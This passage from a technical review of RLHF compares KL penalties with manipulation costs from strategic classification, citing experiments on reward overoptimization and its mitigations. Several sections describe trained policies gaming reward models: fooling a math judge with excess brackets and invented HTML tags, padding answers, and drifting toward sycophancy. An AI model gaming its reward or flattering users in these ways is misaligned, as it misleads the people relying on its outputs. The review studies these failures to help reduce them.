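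The rule is a much better guide to how fast a budget should grow than to how large it should be. Nobody has measured p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized stand-in for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The gain they can guarantee also stops growing earlier than the cap does. To show that a gain of this order is possible, they take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this method ranks 774 responses. The policy then draws about e^K of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and keeps the best, much as best-of-n does.

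This guaranteed gain levels off at a budget of about log(p√(2M)). For large p and M, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of √2 of the cap. But with p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the guarantee levels off at 2.0 nats and the cap at 8.7, so a designer has a wide range of budgets to choose from. Other theory doesn't narrow this range. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives advice on how many prompts and sampled responses to use, but derives no explicit rule for the number of preference labels.

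### The 2026 experiment

To test the growth with M, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 opening prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and drew 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They split the responses to each prompt into 300 pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled each pair. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labeled pairs.

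They evaluated the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n at many values of n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted curves of the form a + b f(M) to these peaks across ten dataset sizes, using four choices of f.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the predicted curve, √log M, had an R² of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. R² was 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The experiment therefore rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this proxy it can't distinguish √log M from log M (a paired test gave a p-value of 1.000). With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, log M fitted very slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for √log M.

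The two curves are hard to separate because √log M is nearly a straight line in log M over this range. A line through its endpoints differs from it by at most 4% of the total rise. The tests still favored √log M over log M for the two larger proxies with accurate labels.

The fit supports the shape of the law more than the model behind it. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain in this experiment, because none of the evaluated responses appeared in the comparisons. The proxies could only help by generalizing from similar responses, and the model represents that generalization with a single number, p. The fits also don't test the predicted size of the gain, because the intercept a is free. Finally, some of the benefit credited to M may come from the variety of prompts, because larger datasets always included more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt.

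The gold rewards were not normally distributed either, and leaned toward low scores in all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The law fitted anyway, which suggests that it does not depend on the exact distribution. But the researchers reweighted or selected sampled responses instead of training a policy, and they leave policy training and human preferences for future work. PPO falls well short of the limit at a given KL distance, so a KL budget that suits best-of-n may not suit PPO.

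### Why the theory predicts no fall

Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization. Their theorem caps the gain, but it doesn't show that gold reward falls beyond that point. In the part of the proof that shows what is achievable, gold reward cannot fall.

Here the proxy is the posterior mean, which is a response's expected gold reward given all the comparisons. For any policy that relies only on the comparisons and the prompt, average gold reward then equals average proxy reward. A larger KL budget K never lowers the highest average proxy reward that a policy can reach, so it can't lower the optimized policy's average gold reward either. Gold reward rises with √K and then levels off.

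The posterior mean is safe to maximize because it already accounts for error. In the earlier example of a noisy proxy, it would lower a score of 3 to 2. It would give a response unlike anything in the data the pool's average, so maximizing it wouldn't push the policy toward such responses. Ordinary reward-model training guarantees neither adjustment. It fits the available comparisons and may give an unfamiliar response a very high score. The experiment doesn't show whether trained reward models make these adjustments, because it fits only the peak of each curve.

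Predicting a fall in gold reward requires an assumption about the proxy's errors. Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to a KL distance. The upper bound on gold reward then becomes a square-root term minus a linear one, much like the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. The linear term comes from the assumption, so the result identifies a kind of error that would produce a fall but doesn't show that reward models make it.

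Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a similar selection problem in which the agent maximizes its proxy without limit. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Each preference comparison supplies at most one bit of that information. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, so an intermediate amount of optimization is best.

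Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate how much gold reward is lost by tilting toward the proxy instead of the gold reward. The loss depends on exp(error/β), where the error is a response's proxy reward minus its gold reward. In the three-response example, the exploit has an error of 4 and the other two responses have none. Using the proxy therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit against the ordinary answer by about 55 at β = 1 and by almost 3,000 at β = 0.5, compared with using the gold reward. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share, and models built from the same base model often share errors.

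## Whether a KL penalty discourages gaming more than genuine improvement

A KL penalty would be a good defense against reward-model errors if it penalized gaming more than genuine improvement, but the penalty on a response depends only on how much likelier the policy has made it. For image generators, He and colleagues point out that only proxy reward distinguishes two images that start out equally likely. If their proxy rewards are also equal, both images become likelier by the same factor, even if one is a real improvement and the other is an exploit.

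Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, and a better answer and an exploit 5% each. The ordinary answer has a proxy reward of 0, and the other two each have a reward of 2. At β = 1, the tilted policy gives the better answer and the exploit 22.5% each. The penalty keeps equally rewarded responses at their reference odds, so a better answer that started out 19 times as likely as the exploit would stay 19 times as likely. Preserving that advantage is useful, because without a penalty any mixture of the two answers would maximize the objective.

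If the reward model also scores the exploit higher, by 0.5 for example, the better answer remains more likely only if the reference policy makes it more than exp(0.5/β) times as likely as the exploit. That factor is 1.65 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.1, and about 72 billion at β = 0.02, a value that worked well for InstructGPT. The penalty therefore favors improvement only where exploits are less likely than better answers under the reference policy, and the required ratio depends on β and the size of the reward model's error.

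### Which exploits start out rare

Reference policies usually learn from human writing, so their probabilities contain some information about quality. They assign low probability to text that no person would write, so a KL penalty can help a lot when the exploit is text of that kind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a test in which a small language model judged solutions to school math problems. The judge was given the correct answers, but policies trained without a penalty learned to exploit it with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% of problems correct to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it.

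When a fixed rule replaced the judge in checking answers, the same policy reached 72.9% accuracy without a penalty and 72.4% with one. For a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The rule left few errors for the policies to exploit, so the penalty mostly held back improvement.

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, is harder to prevent this way. People often write agreeable replies, so a reference policy may well give them substantial probability. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much tilting changes the share of sycophantic responses to a prompt:

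change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of sycophantic responses under the reference policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over sycophantic and corrective responses. If p is 30%, m₁ is 3 and m₀ is 2, then Z is 2.3 and the share rises to 39%. If p were 1%, the share would rise only to 1.5%. A reference policy that stays confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes is therefore largely protected from becoming sycophantic, unless β is so low that a few very high-scoring responses dominate m₁.

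To test whether real reward models favor agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. The scores predicted these changes even though they came from one model's responses and the sampling used another's. The experiment tested selection, not KL-penalized training, but a PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

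A policy can also exploit the reward model by writing longer answers, which requires no unusual text. In other experiments on the InstructGPT task, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. A simple model shows how small the KL penalty for this can be. Suppose the reference policy stops after each sentence with probability one half, so its answers average two sentences. A policy that lowers this probability to one tenth averages ten sentences, at a KL distance of 3.7 nats. With β at 0.02, the penalty is 0.07 units of reward. This penalty is the same whether the extra sentences are informative or padding, as long as the reference policy would have continued in the same way.

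### Separate costs in strategic classification

Studying and cheating are different activities, so one can take more effort than the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a teacher who sees only marks can get a student to study. The student divides a fixed amount of effort among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, whereas each shortcut raises only one.

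Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test mark and 2 to the homework mark, while an hour spent on a shortcut adds 3 points to one mark and none to the other. If only the test counts, the test shortcut is the best use of time. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour on either shortcut adds 1.5. Studying is at least as good as either shortcut when the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

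If the shortcuts add 5 points an hour, no weights work, because the student can get the same marks from 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying as from an hour of studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when this kind of substitution is possible, no rule that rewards higher marks can get the student to study, and that otherwise a weighted sum of the marks is enough. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies the same problem for pass-or-fail decisions, with more general costs and with people who may not fully understand the rule.

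In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the teacher knows which activities are worthwhile. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that distinguishing gaming from improvement requires knowing what causes what. Suppose an employer favors applicants who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more are improving if contributing builds skill, but gaming if skilled people merely tend to contribute more.

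Whether people improve or only game a measure depends on their costs as well as on whether the measured feature causes the quality being judged. An employer might use only a test score, which reflects skill but does not create it. Applicants may still become more skilled if it costs them less to learn the subject and raise the score together than to raise the score alone.

Several models in this literature assume a cost that is zero for changes that don't improve the true label and rises with improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that a general procedure for constructing such costs could also determine which of two related variables causes the other, which observational data generally cannot show. Their theorem does not cover KL penalties, but similar reasoning applies. A cost that separates gaming from improvement has to include information about what makes a response good. The log ratio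 between two policies contains that information only to the extent that the reference policy's probabilities are higher for better responses.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) avoid the causal question by assuming that anyone who acquires new features gets the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had them. Each feature has its own cost per unit, and people change whichever one raises their score most per unit of cost. Because the chance of a good outcome never falls as a feature rises, no response can make anyone less qualified.

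This changes the best threshold. In the loan example, the bank should set it at 10 if nobody responds and at 14 if every response is gaming. The best threshold lies between those values if the chance of repayment rises steadily with the balance, passes one half at 10, and improves for applicants who add to their balance. But it is a strong assumption that raising the measured feature improves the outcome. In the school admissions example, it would mean that buying books improves a child's prospects even if nobody reads them.

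### What happened when the penalty varied

If the KL penalty held back exploits more than improvements, a penalized policy should have a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using penalties of different strengths. Gold reward depended only on the KL distance the policy reached. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping an unpenalized run early.

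With the KL penalty, the policy earned a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable improvement in quality.

This result fits a penalty that weighs every nat of KL equally, which affects how far the policy moves but not whether it moves toward exploits or improvements. It equally fits the view that the penalty is just a way to stop training, in which case calling it a manipulation cost adds little. The team warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's built-in restraint on each update also slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. This restraint seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the team did not know why.

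Later evidence suggests that a KL penalty is not always equivalent to early stopping. In one set of instruction-following experiments, the gradient regularization study used early stopping for every method, and the penalty still helped. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it. The gain was about 4 points at 0.5 billion parameters and about 6 points at 1.5 billion. These results show that the penalty can do more than choose a stopping point, but they don't show that it selected against exploits, because the runs used a different algorithm and did not compare policies at equal KL distances.

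### KL distance that brings no reward

PPO moves a greater KL distance from the reference policy than best-of-n does, partly because each PPO update builds on the last, whereas best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, PPO's KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as we would expect if successive updates push the policy in a similar direction.

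Many of those changes may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference policy uses "big" and "large" equally often, and training leaves the policy always using "large". Each such choice adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. Ten in a response add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-n sampling adds with n = 1,000, yet the response may be no better and score no higher. A single choice between "yes" and "no" can also add 0.69 nats, and it can reverse the meaning of an answer.

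A rational loan applicant would not pay for a change that brings no benefit, but an unpenalized policy can make useless changes without lowering its objective. With a KL penalty, these changes lower the objective, which may be why the penalized policies had higher proxy reward at the same KL distance. The penalty discourages changes that don't raise the score, but exploits and improvements both raise it.

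### Resetting the reference and smoothing the reward

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. In theory, this only lowers the price. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds give

ρ(y) exp(k r(y)/β) / Z.

A single run at β/k has the same optimal policy, so five rounds at β = 0.3 should end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.06.

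*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resets with a fixed KL penalty on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, no fixed β reached as high a gold reward as resets did. The policy's summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model by about 8 points and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 16. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well either way.

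The exact optimum is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how training approaches it. Knowing the total KL penalty is therefore not enough to predict how good the policy will be. The study attributes the difference to the shape of the proxy reward. If similar responses have similar true quality, a proxy that gives them very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. Narrow peaks in the proxy reward are therefore less trustworthy than broad ones. After proxy reward leveled off in each round, continued training moved the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was also more accurate on the policy's own responses.

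Gradient regularization targets those regions directly by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared gradient of the average proxy reward. This penalty is large when small weight changes would change that average a lot. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, it raised the win rate on instructions from 52.8% under the KL penalty to 59.2%. With the math judge that policies had learned to fool, the larger policy solved 67.8% of problems, compared with 55.5% under the KL penalty.

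These results suggest that something other than distance from the reference can help separate exploits from improvements. The theory behind them is less secure, because it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The method could also favor a broad region where the proxy is wrong, as noted in the study. A reward model that consistently overrates agreement might have such a region.

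### Penalizing only suspicious samples

He et al. argue that only samples with misleading proxy rewards need a penalty. To look for these samples, their method, GARDO, ranks each image within its batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. It applies the KL penalty only to images that rank much higher on the proxy than on the others, which are about 10% of all images. GARDO also periodically resets the reference policy and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

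One of its tests used a proxy that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, color and position. The table shows results after 2,000 training steps. The preference score comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that GARDO does not use to select images.

| Training | Proxy score | Preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
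| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |

GARDO matched the proxy score of unpenalized training and avoided most of the loss in preference score. The uniform penalty still produced the images with the highest preference score, but did worse on the task. The last row shows that part of GARDO's advantage comes from the diversity weighting, and none of these rows separates the effect of the selective penalty from that of the resets.

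A counting task gives clearer evidence that a uniform penalty holds back real improvement. The models trained on prompts for one to nine objects. Accuracy started at 28% and rose to 77% both without a penalty and with GARDO, but only to 56% with a uniform penalty at β = 0.01 and 41% at β = 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, which were absent from training, accuracy was 38% with GARDO, 28% without a penalty, and 9% with the uniform penalty at β = 0.04.

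GARDO penalizes divergence more where the proxy looks unreliable, so its penalty more closely matches the harm done by gaming. It compares scores from several reward models because a real improvement should raise several measures, while an exploit may raise only one. This requires reward models that make different mistakes. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of bias toward agreement across a range of reward models, so comparing their scores could miss much of the sycophancy they encourage.

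Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the behavior directly, by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that prevents sycophancy from increasing is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the earlier example with β = 1, this amount is 0.41, and subtracting it lowers the share of sycophantic responses from 39% back to 30%. They prove that no other policy that prevents the increase is closer in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum, but they have not trained a model with the correction. The correction also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

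## Changing a distribution compared with moving individual features

A KL penalty depends on two distributions over responses, whereas a manipulation cost depends on one person's features before and after a change. To compare them, we can add up the manipulation costs across a population. The total is a transport cost, which, like KL, is a function of two distributions. The two functions behave very differently and agree exactly only in a special case. In this section, x again stands for an applicant's features instead of a prompt.

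### Adding up individual costs

A transport cost is the least total movement cost needed to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the cheapest way to reshape one pile of dirt into another. A transport plan m(x, x') records how much dirt goes from each place x to each place x'. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, then

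T(p, q) = min Σ m(x, x') c(x, x'),

where the minimum runs over all plans that take p(x) away from each x and deliver q(x') to each x'. When c is a power of a distance, the matching root of this minimum is a Wasserstein distance.

Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, give an example in which strategic applicants change the distribution by moving between levels. At first, 10% of people are at level 1, the best level, 40% are at level 2 and 50% are at level 3. Moving up one level costs 0.3, and going from level 3 to level 1 costs 1.2. For a loan worth 1 to the applicant, the lender's best policy is to approve everyone at level 1, 70% of people at level 2 and nobody at level 3. Someone at level 3 then nets 0.4 by moving to level 2, but would lose 0.2 by going to level 1. Someone at level 2 nets 0.7 whether she stays or moves up, and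 the model assumes that people break ties by moving up. Half the population therefore ends at level 1 and half at level 2. The average cost is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.27, and no other set of moves reaches the same distribution at a lower average cost.

The same holds whenever everyone chooses a best response. Total benefit depends only on the final distribution of people. If another set of moves produced the same distribution at a lower total cost, total benefit minus cost would be higher, so at least one person would have had a better move available. The total manipulation cost therefore equals the transport cost between the old and new populations.

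In this example, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.92 nats, which does not depend on the prices of 0.3 and 1.2.

### Moving points and reweighting them

With a transport cost, the highest value the population can reach is

max over q of {E_q[f] − T(p, q)} = E_p[max over x' of {f(x') − c(x, x')}].

With a KL penalty, the highest value a policy can reach is, as derived earlier,

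max over π of {E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)} = β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)].

The movement formula finds the best destination for each starting point, then averages over the starting points. KL changes the weights of existing responses instead of moving them to new destinations. The KL formula averages exp(r/β) over the responses that the reference policy already gives, so each response adds to the value only through its own reward and probability.

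Both formulas have a version for a fixed budget. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, consider an adversary who alters data to raise a model's loss, with a limit δ on the transport cost. The most the adversary can achieve is

min over λ ≥ 0 of {λδ + E_p[max over x' of {f(x') − λ c(x, x')}]}.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of movement and plays the same role as the weight in Lv and colleagues' objective for applicants. When a best altered distribution exists and the limit on movement is binding, the adversary produces that distribution by moving each point to its own best response under the penalty λ. With a KL limit of K, the corresponding expression is the minimum over β of βK + β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)], which is the bound from the earlier entropy inequality with t = 1/β.

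*Zeroth-Order Methods for Convex-Concave Minmax Problems* (Maheshwari, Chiu and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds of movement in one model. Agents respond strategically to a classifier, and an adversary then shifts the data further within a transport budget, because the designer may have modeled the agents' behavior incorrectly.

The choice of cost greatly affects the outcome in the three-response example, where the ordinary answer (90%), the better answer (9%) and the exploit (1%) have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose that turning an ordinary answer into a better one costs 0.6, and turning either into an exploit costs 2.7. An ordinary answer nets 0.4 by becoming a better one and 0.3 by becoming an exploit, so all the ordinary answers become better ones, and the existing better answers stay as they are. Average gold reward rises to 0.98, compared with at most about 0.095 under any KL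 penalty. If the exploit cost 2.5, every ordinary answer would become an exploit and gold reward would fall to −0.82. A cost on moves can therefore stop gaming entirely, but only if gaming takes enough extra effort.

The two formulas also have different limits. As β falls to zero, the KL value approaches the highest reward among responses the reference policy can give. As the penalty for moving features falls to zero, the value under feature movement approaches the highest reward at any point, including those where nobody started.

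### Similarity, new responses and individual movers

KL does not depend on how similar two responses are. Suppose a reference policy outputs "The shop opens at nine" 90% of the time, "The shop opens at 9" 5% of the time, and "The shop is closed today" 5% of the time. A policy that always outputs the second sentence is 3.0 nats from the reference, and so is one that always outputs the third. If a change of wording costs 0.1 and a change of meaning costs 1, the transport cost is 0.14 for the policy that always outputs the second sentence and 0.95 for the policy that always outputs the third. KL stays the same when the responses are relabeled in the same way in both the reference and the trained policy.

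The KL penalty is infinite for any response that the reference never gives, even if it is nearly identical to one that the reference does give. Suppose all applicants declare their balances in whole thousands, and one in a hundred then changes theirs from 9 to 9.5. At 0.5 per thousand, the manipulation cost is 0.25 for each of them, and the population average is 0.0025. The KL divergence is infinite because nobody declared a balance of 9.5 before. For language models the penalty stays finite, but it can still be large for a tiny edit. If the reference policy makes a particular spelling mistake once in a million times, always making it adds 13.8 nats.

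Finally, KL does not record which original response became which new one. In the example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, the share of people at level 2 rises from 40% to 50%. Everyone who was at level 2 has moved to level 1, and everyone now at level 2 came from level 3. The transport plan contains this information, but KL uses only the two percentages, from which it looks as if most people at level 2 stayed there.

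A trained language model samples a new response instead of editing one from the reference policy, so there are no individual moves to record. We could pair the two models' responses, for instance by giving both models the same random numbers, but KL would be the same under any pairing. Some questions from strategic classification therefore cannot be asked, because they depend on how each individual moved. Jury's errors, for example, depend on matching each person's final features with her original label. We would also have to follow an individual's move to find how much a creditworthy applicant had to spend raising her balance to get a loan.

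### When the two agree exactly

Reweighting and movement give the same result when the reference distribution is Gaussian (normal) and the reward is linear. Let the reference have mean μ and variance σ² in every direction, and let the reward be w·y. Its density is proportional to exp(−|y − μ|²/(2σ²)), and tilting multiplies this by exp(w·y/β). Completing the square gives a density proportional to

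exp(−|y − μ − σ²w/β|²/(2σ²)).

This is the same bell curve with its mean shifted by s = σ²w/β. At a point y, the log ratio of the new density to the old is (2s·(y − μ) − |s|²)/(2σ²). Under the new distribution y − μ averages s, so

KL = |s|²/(2σ²).

If each individual instead has a quadratic movement cost of β|y' − y|²/(2σ²), the best response maximizes w·y' minus this cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = β(y' − y)/σ², so y' = y + σ²w/β. Everyone moves by s = σ²w/β, regardless of starting point, and incurs a cost of β|s|²/(2σ²), which equals β times the KL divergence. The final distributions, total costs and optimal values all match.

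For example, suppose balances have a standard deviation of 2 (in thousands), β is 1, and each extra thousand improves loan terms by an amount worth 0.5. The tilted distribution is 2 thousand higher, at a KL distance of 0.5 nats. The matching quadratic movement cost is 0.125 per squared thousand, as in the first loan example. Under that cost, each applicant adds 2 thousand and incurs a cost of 0.5.

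If features have different spreads or are correlated, the matching cost is (β/2)(x' − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x' − x), where Σ is their covariance matrix. This is β/2 times the squared Mahalanobis distance. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) uses a cost of the same form for increases in features, (x' − x)ᵀB(x' − x), where B can be any positive definite matrix.

In strategic classification, though, B describes how hard features are to change, while Σ describes how much they vary between people. Applicants' ages vary widely, so the KL penalty for raising the average age by a year would be small, even though no applicant can change her age.

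The match also fails when the reward is not linear. Suppose the standard deviation is still 2, β is still 1 and the cost is still 0.125 per squared thousand, but the mean balance is 8 and the bank approves everyone with at least 10. Approval is worth 1 and rejection −1. With the movement cost, everyone between 6 and 10 raises her balance to exactly 10, which leaves a gap below 10 and raises the approval rate from 16% to 84%. The KL penalty instead multiplies the odds of approval by e², which raises the rate to 58% and creates neither a spike at 10 nor a gap below it. A KL penalty therefore rules out the typical best response in strategic classification, because the spike would have an infinite KL divergence from the original population.

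### Talagrand's inequality

For Gaussian references, a small KL divergence guarantees a small amount of movement. Let W² be the least average squared distance needed to turn the reference into a new distribution. Talagrand proved that, for a Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction,

W² ≤ 2σ² KL.

A KL budget of K nats therefore limits the root-mean-square movement to σ√(2K). With σ = 2 thousand, a budget of 0.5 nats allows a movement of 2 thousand, which is exactly how far the population with the linear reward moves. A budget of 2 nats allows 4 thousand. The constant in this bound does not increase with the number of features.

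Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, give a short proof for one dimension with σ = 1. Let M be the increasing function that turns the reference into the new distribution by matching their percentiles. Then

KL = E[(M(x) − x)²]/2 + E[M'(x) − 1 − log M'(x)].

The first term is half the average squared movement. The second term is never negative, because z − 1 is at least log z, so dropping it gives the inequality. The second term is zero only if M' is 1 everywhere, so that every point moves by the same amount. Mikulincer (2019) notes in *Stability of Talagrand's Gaussian transport-entropy inequality via the Föllmer process* that shifts are the only cases of equality in any dimension. For every other change to a Gaussian, the KL penalty is strictly larger than the matching quadratic movement cost.

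If the movement cost never exceeds β KL, then for any reward, the optimal value with the movement cost is at least as high as with the KL penalty. In the bank example, the average payoff after costs is 0.24 with the movement cost and −0.30 with the KL penalty. Gozlan and Léonard also prove the converse, that if the optimal value with the movement cost is at least as high for every reward, then the movement cost never exceeds β KL.

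They prove a similar equivalence related to the earlier limit on gains, σ√(2K). Suppose the cost of a move is its distance. The average distance moved is at most σ√(2 KL) for every new distribution if and only if every reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance is sub-Gaussian with that σ. Limiting the average distance moved is therefore the same as limiting the gain on all such rewards at once.

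The converse of Talagrand's inequality fails because a small movement can produce any KL divergence. Rounding every balance to the nearest dollar moves nobody by more than 50 cents, but the KL divergence is infinite, since a Gaussian gives every exact amount a probability of zero. A finite KL divergence can be just as poor a guide to the size of the movement. Squeezing the whole population toward its mean never requires a typical movement of more than σ, but squeezing it to a thousandth of its original spread gives a KL divergence of 6.4 nats, and further squeezing raises this without limit.

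Talagrand's inequality also fails when the reference distribution has gaps between possible responses. Suppose a reference policy answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the two answers are a distance D apart. Moving to 60% "yes" shifts a tenth of the responses, so the average squared movement is 0.1D², at a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Moving to only 51% "yes" gives an average squared movement of 0.01D² at about 0.0002 nats. The ratio of squared movement to KL is about 5D² in the first case and 50D² in the second. It grows without limit as the change gets smaller, so no constant can replace 2σ². Responses made of tokens always have gaps between them, so the inequality does not apply to language models in this form.

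A weaker guarantee holds for any reference. If every change of response has a transport cost of 1, regardless of its size, the total cost is the share of responses that have to change. The Csiszár–Kullback–Pinsker inequality limits this share to √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats the limit is 10%, which the shift to 60% "yes" reaches almost exactly. At 2 nats the limit is 100%, and RLHF runs often go well beyond 2 nats. For such runs, KL alone puts no useful limit on how many responses have changed or by how much.

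### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a transport cost. Its motivating example is a model that must label a picture of a small cat as "cat", "kitten", "dog" or "table". The reference policy puts most of its probability on "cat", while one trained policy prefers "kitten" and another prefers "table". KL divergence is infinite for both trained policies, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, puts them at the same distance from the reference. A transport cost that depends on meaning puts the policy that prefers "kitten" much closer to the reference than the one that prefers "table".

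The method compares the two policies' next-token probabilities at each position in a response. The cost of turning one token into another is the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Na and colleagues take the embeddings from the reference policy and keep them fixed.

Computing the exact transport cost at every position would be far too slow with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so Na and colleagues use the Sinkhorn distance, which adds a term that favors spread-out transport plans. This term lets an algorithm find the plan by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until their totals match the two policies' probabilities. They also keep only the 512 nearest neighbors of each token and the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, plus the sampled token. With these changes, training steps take only 2.5% longer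 than with a KL penalty.

The calculation also gives each token a number φ, the rate at which the transport cost rises as the policy gives that token more probability. Training subtracts βφ from the reward, where KL training would subtract β times the log ratio. If the reference always outputs "cat", and "kitten" and "table" are at distances 0.2 and 1 from it, the exact transport problem gives a φ of 0 for "cat", 0.2 for "kitten" and 1 for "table".

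KL divergences over tokens add up to the KL divergence between whole responses, but transport costs do not add up this way. Suppose the reference policy writes "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, and the trained policy always writes "yes yes". If changing one word has a transport cost of 1, the transport cost between whole responses is 1, because half of them need two changes. The token-by-token total is only 0.5, all from the first position, because both policies always follow a first "yes" with a second.

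In the main tests, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 preferred the transport-trained model's responses to the KL-trained model's 60.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. Models trained with five other divergences that use only probability ratios beat the KL-trained model 4% to 54% of the time on summaries and 34% to 56% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the transport-trained model's win rate on summaries fell to 53.2%. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter code model solved 8.8% on its first attempt with the transport penalty and 8.3% with KL.

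It is less clear that the geometry of meaning explains these gains. On summaries, the two penalties were closely correlated (0.92), and the transport penalty tended to be more lenient. Tripling the number of rescaling rounds, which should bring the calculation closer to convergence, lowered the win rate on summaries from 60.8% to 53.6%. The transport penalty correlated only weakly with a standard measure of similarity in meaning between the two policies' responses, at 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue. KL's correlations were even weaker, at 0.17 and 0.02.

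These tests measure win rates, not overoptimization. They compare finished models, each trained with the coefficient that worked best for its penalty, and do not track gold reward as proxy reward rises. A higher win rate could mean that the policy exploited the reward model less, or that a more lenient penalty left the policy more room to improve. The programming result somewhat favors the second explanation, because its reward came from running the code rather than from a learned reward model.

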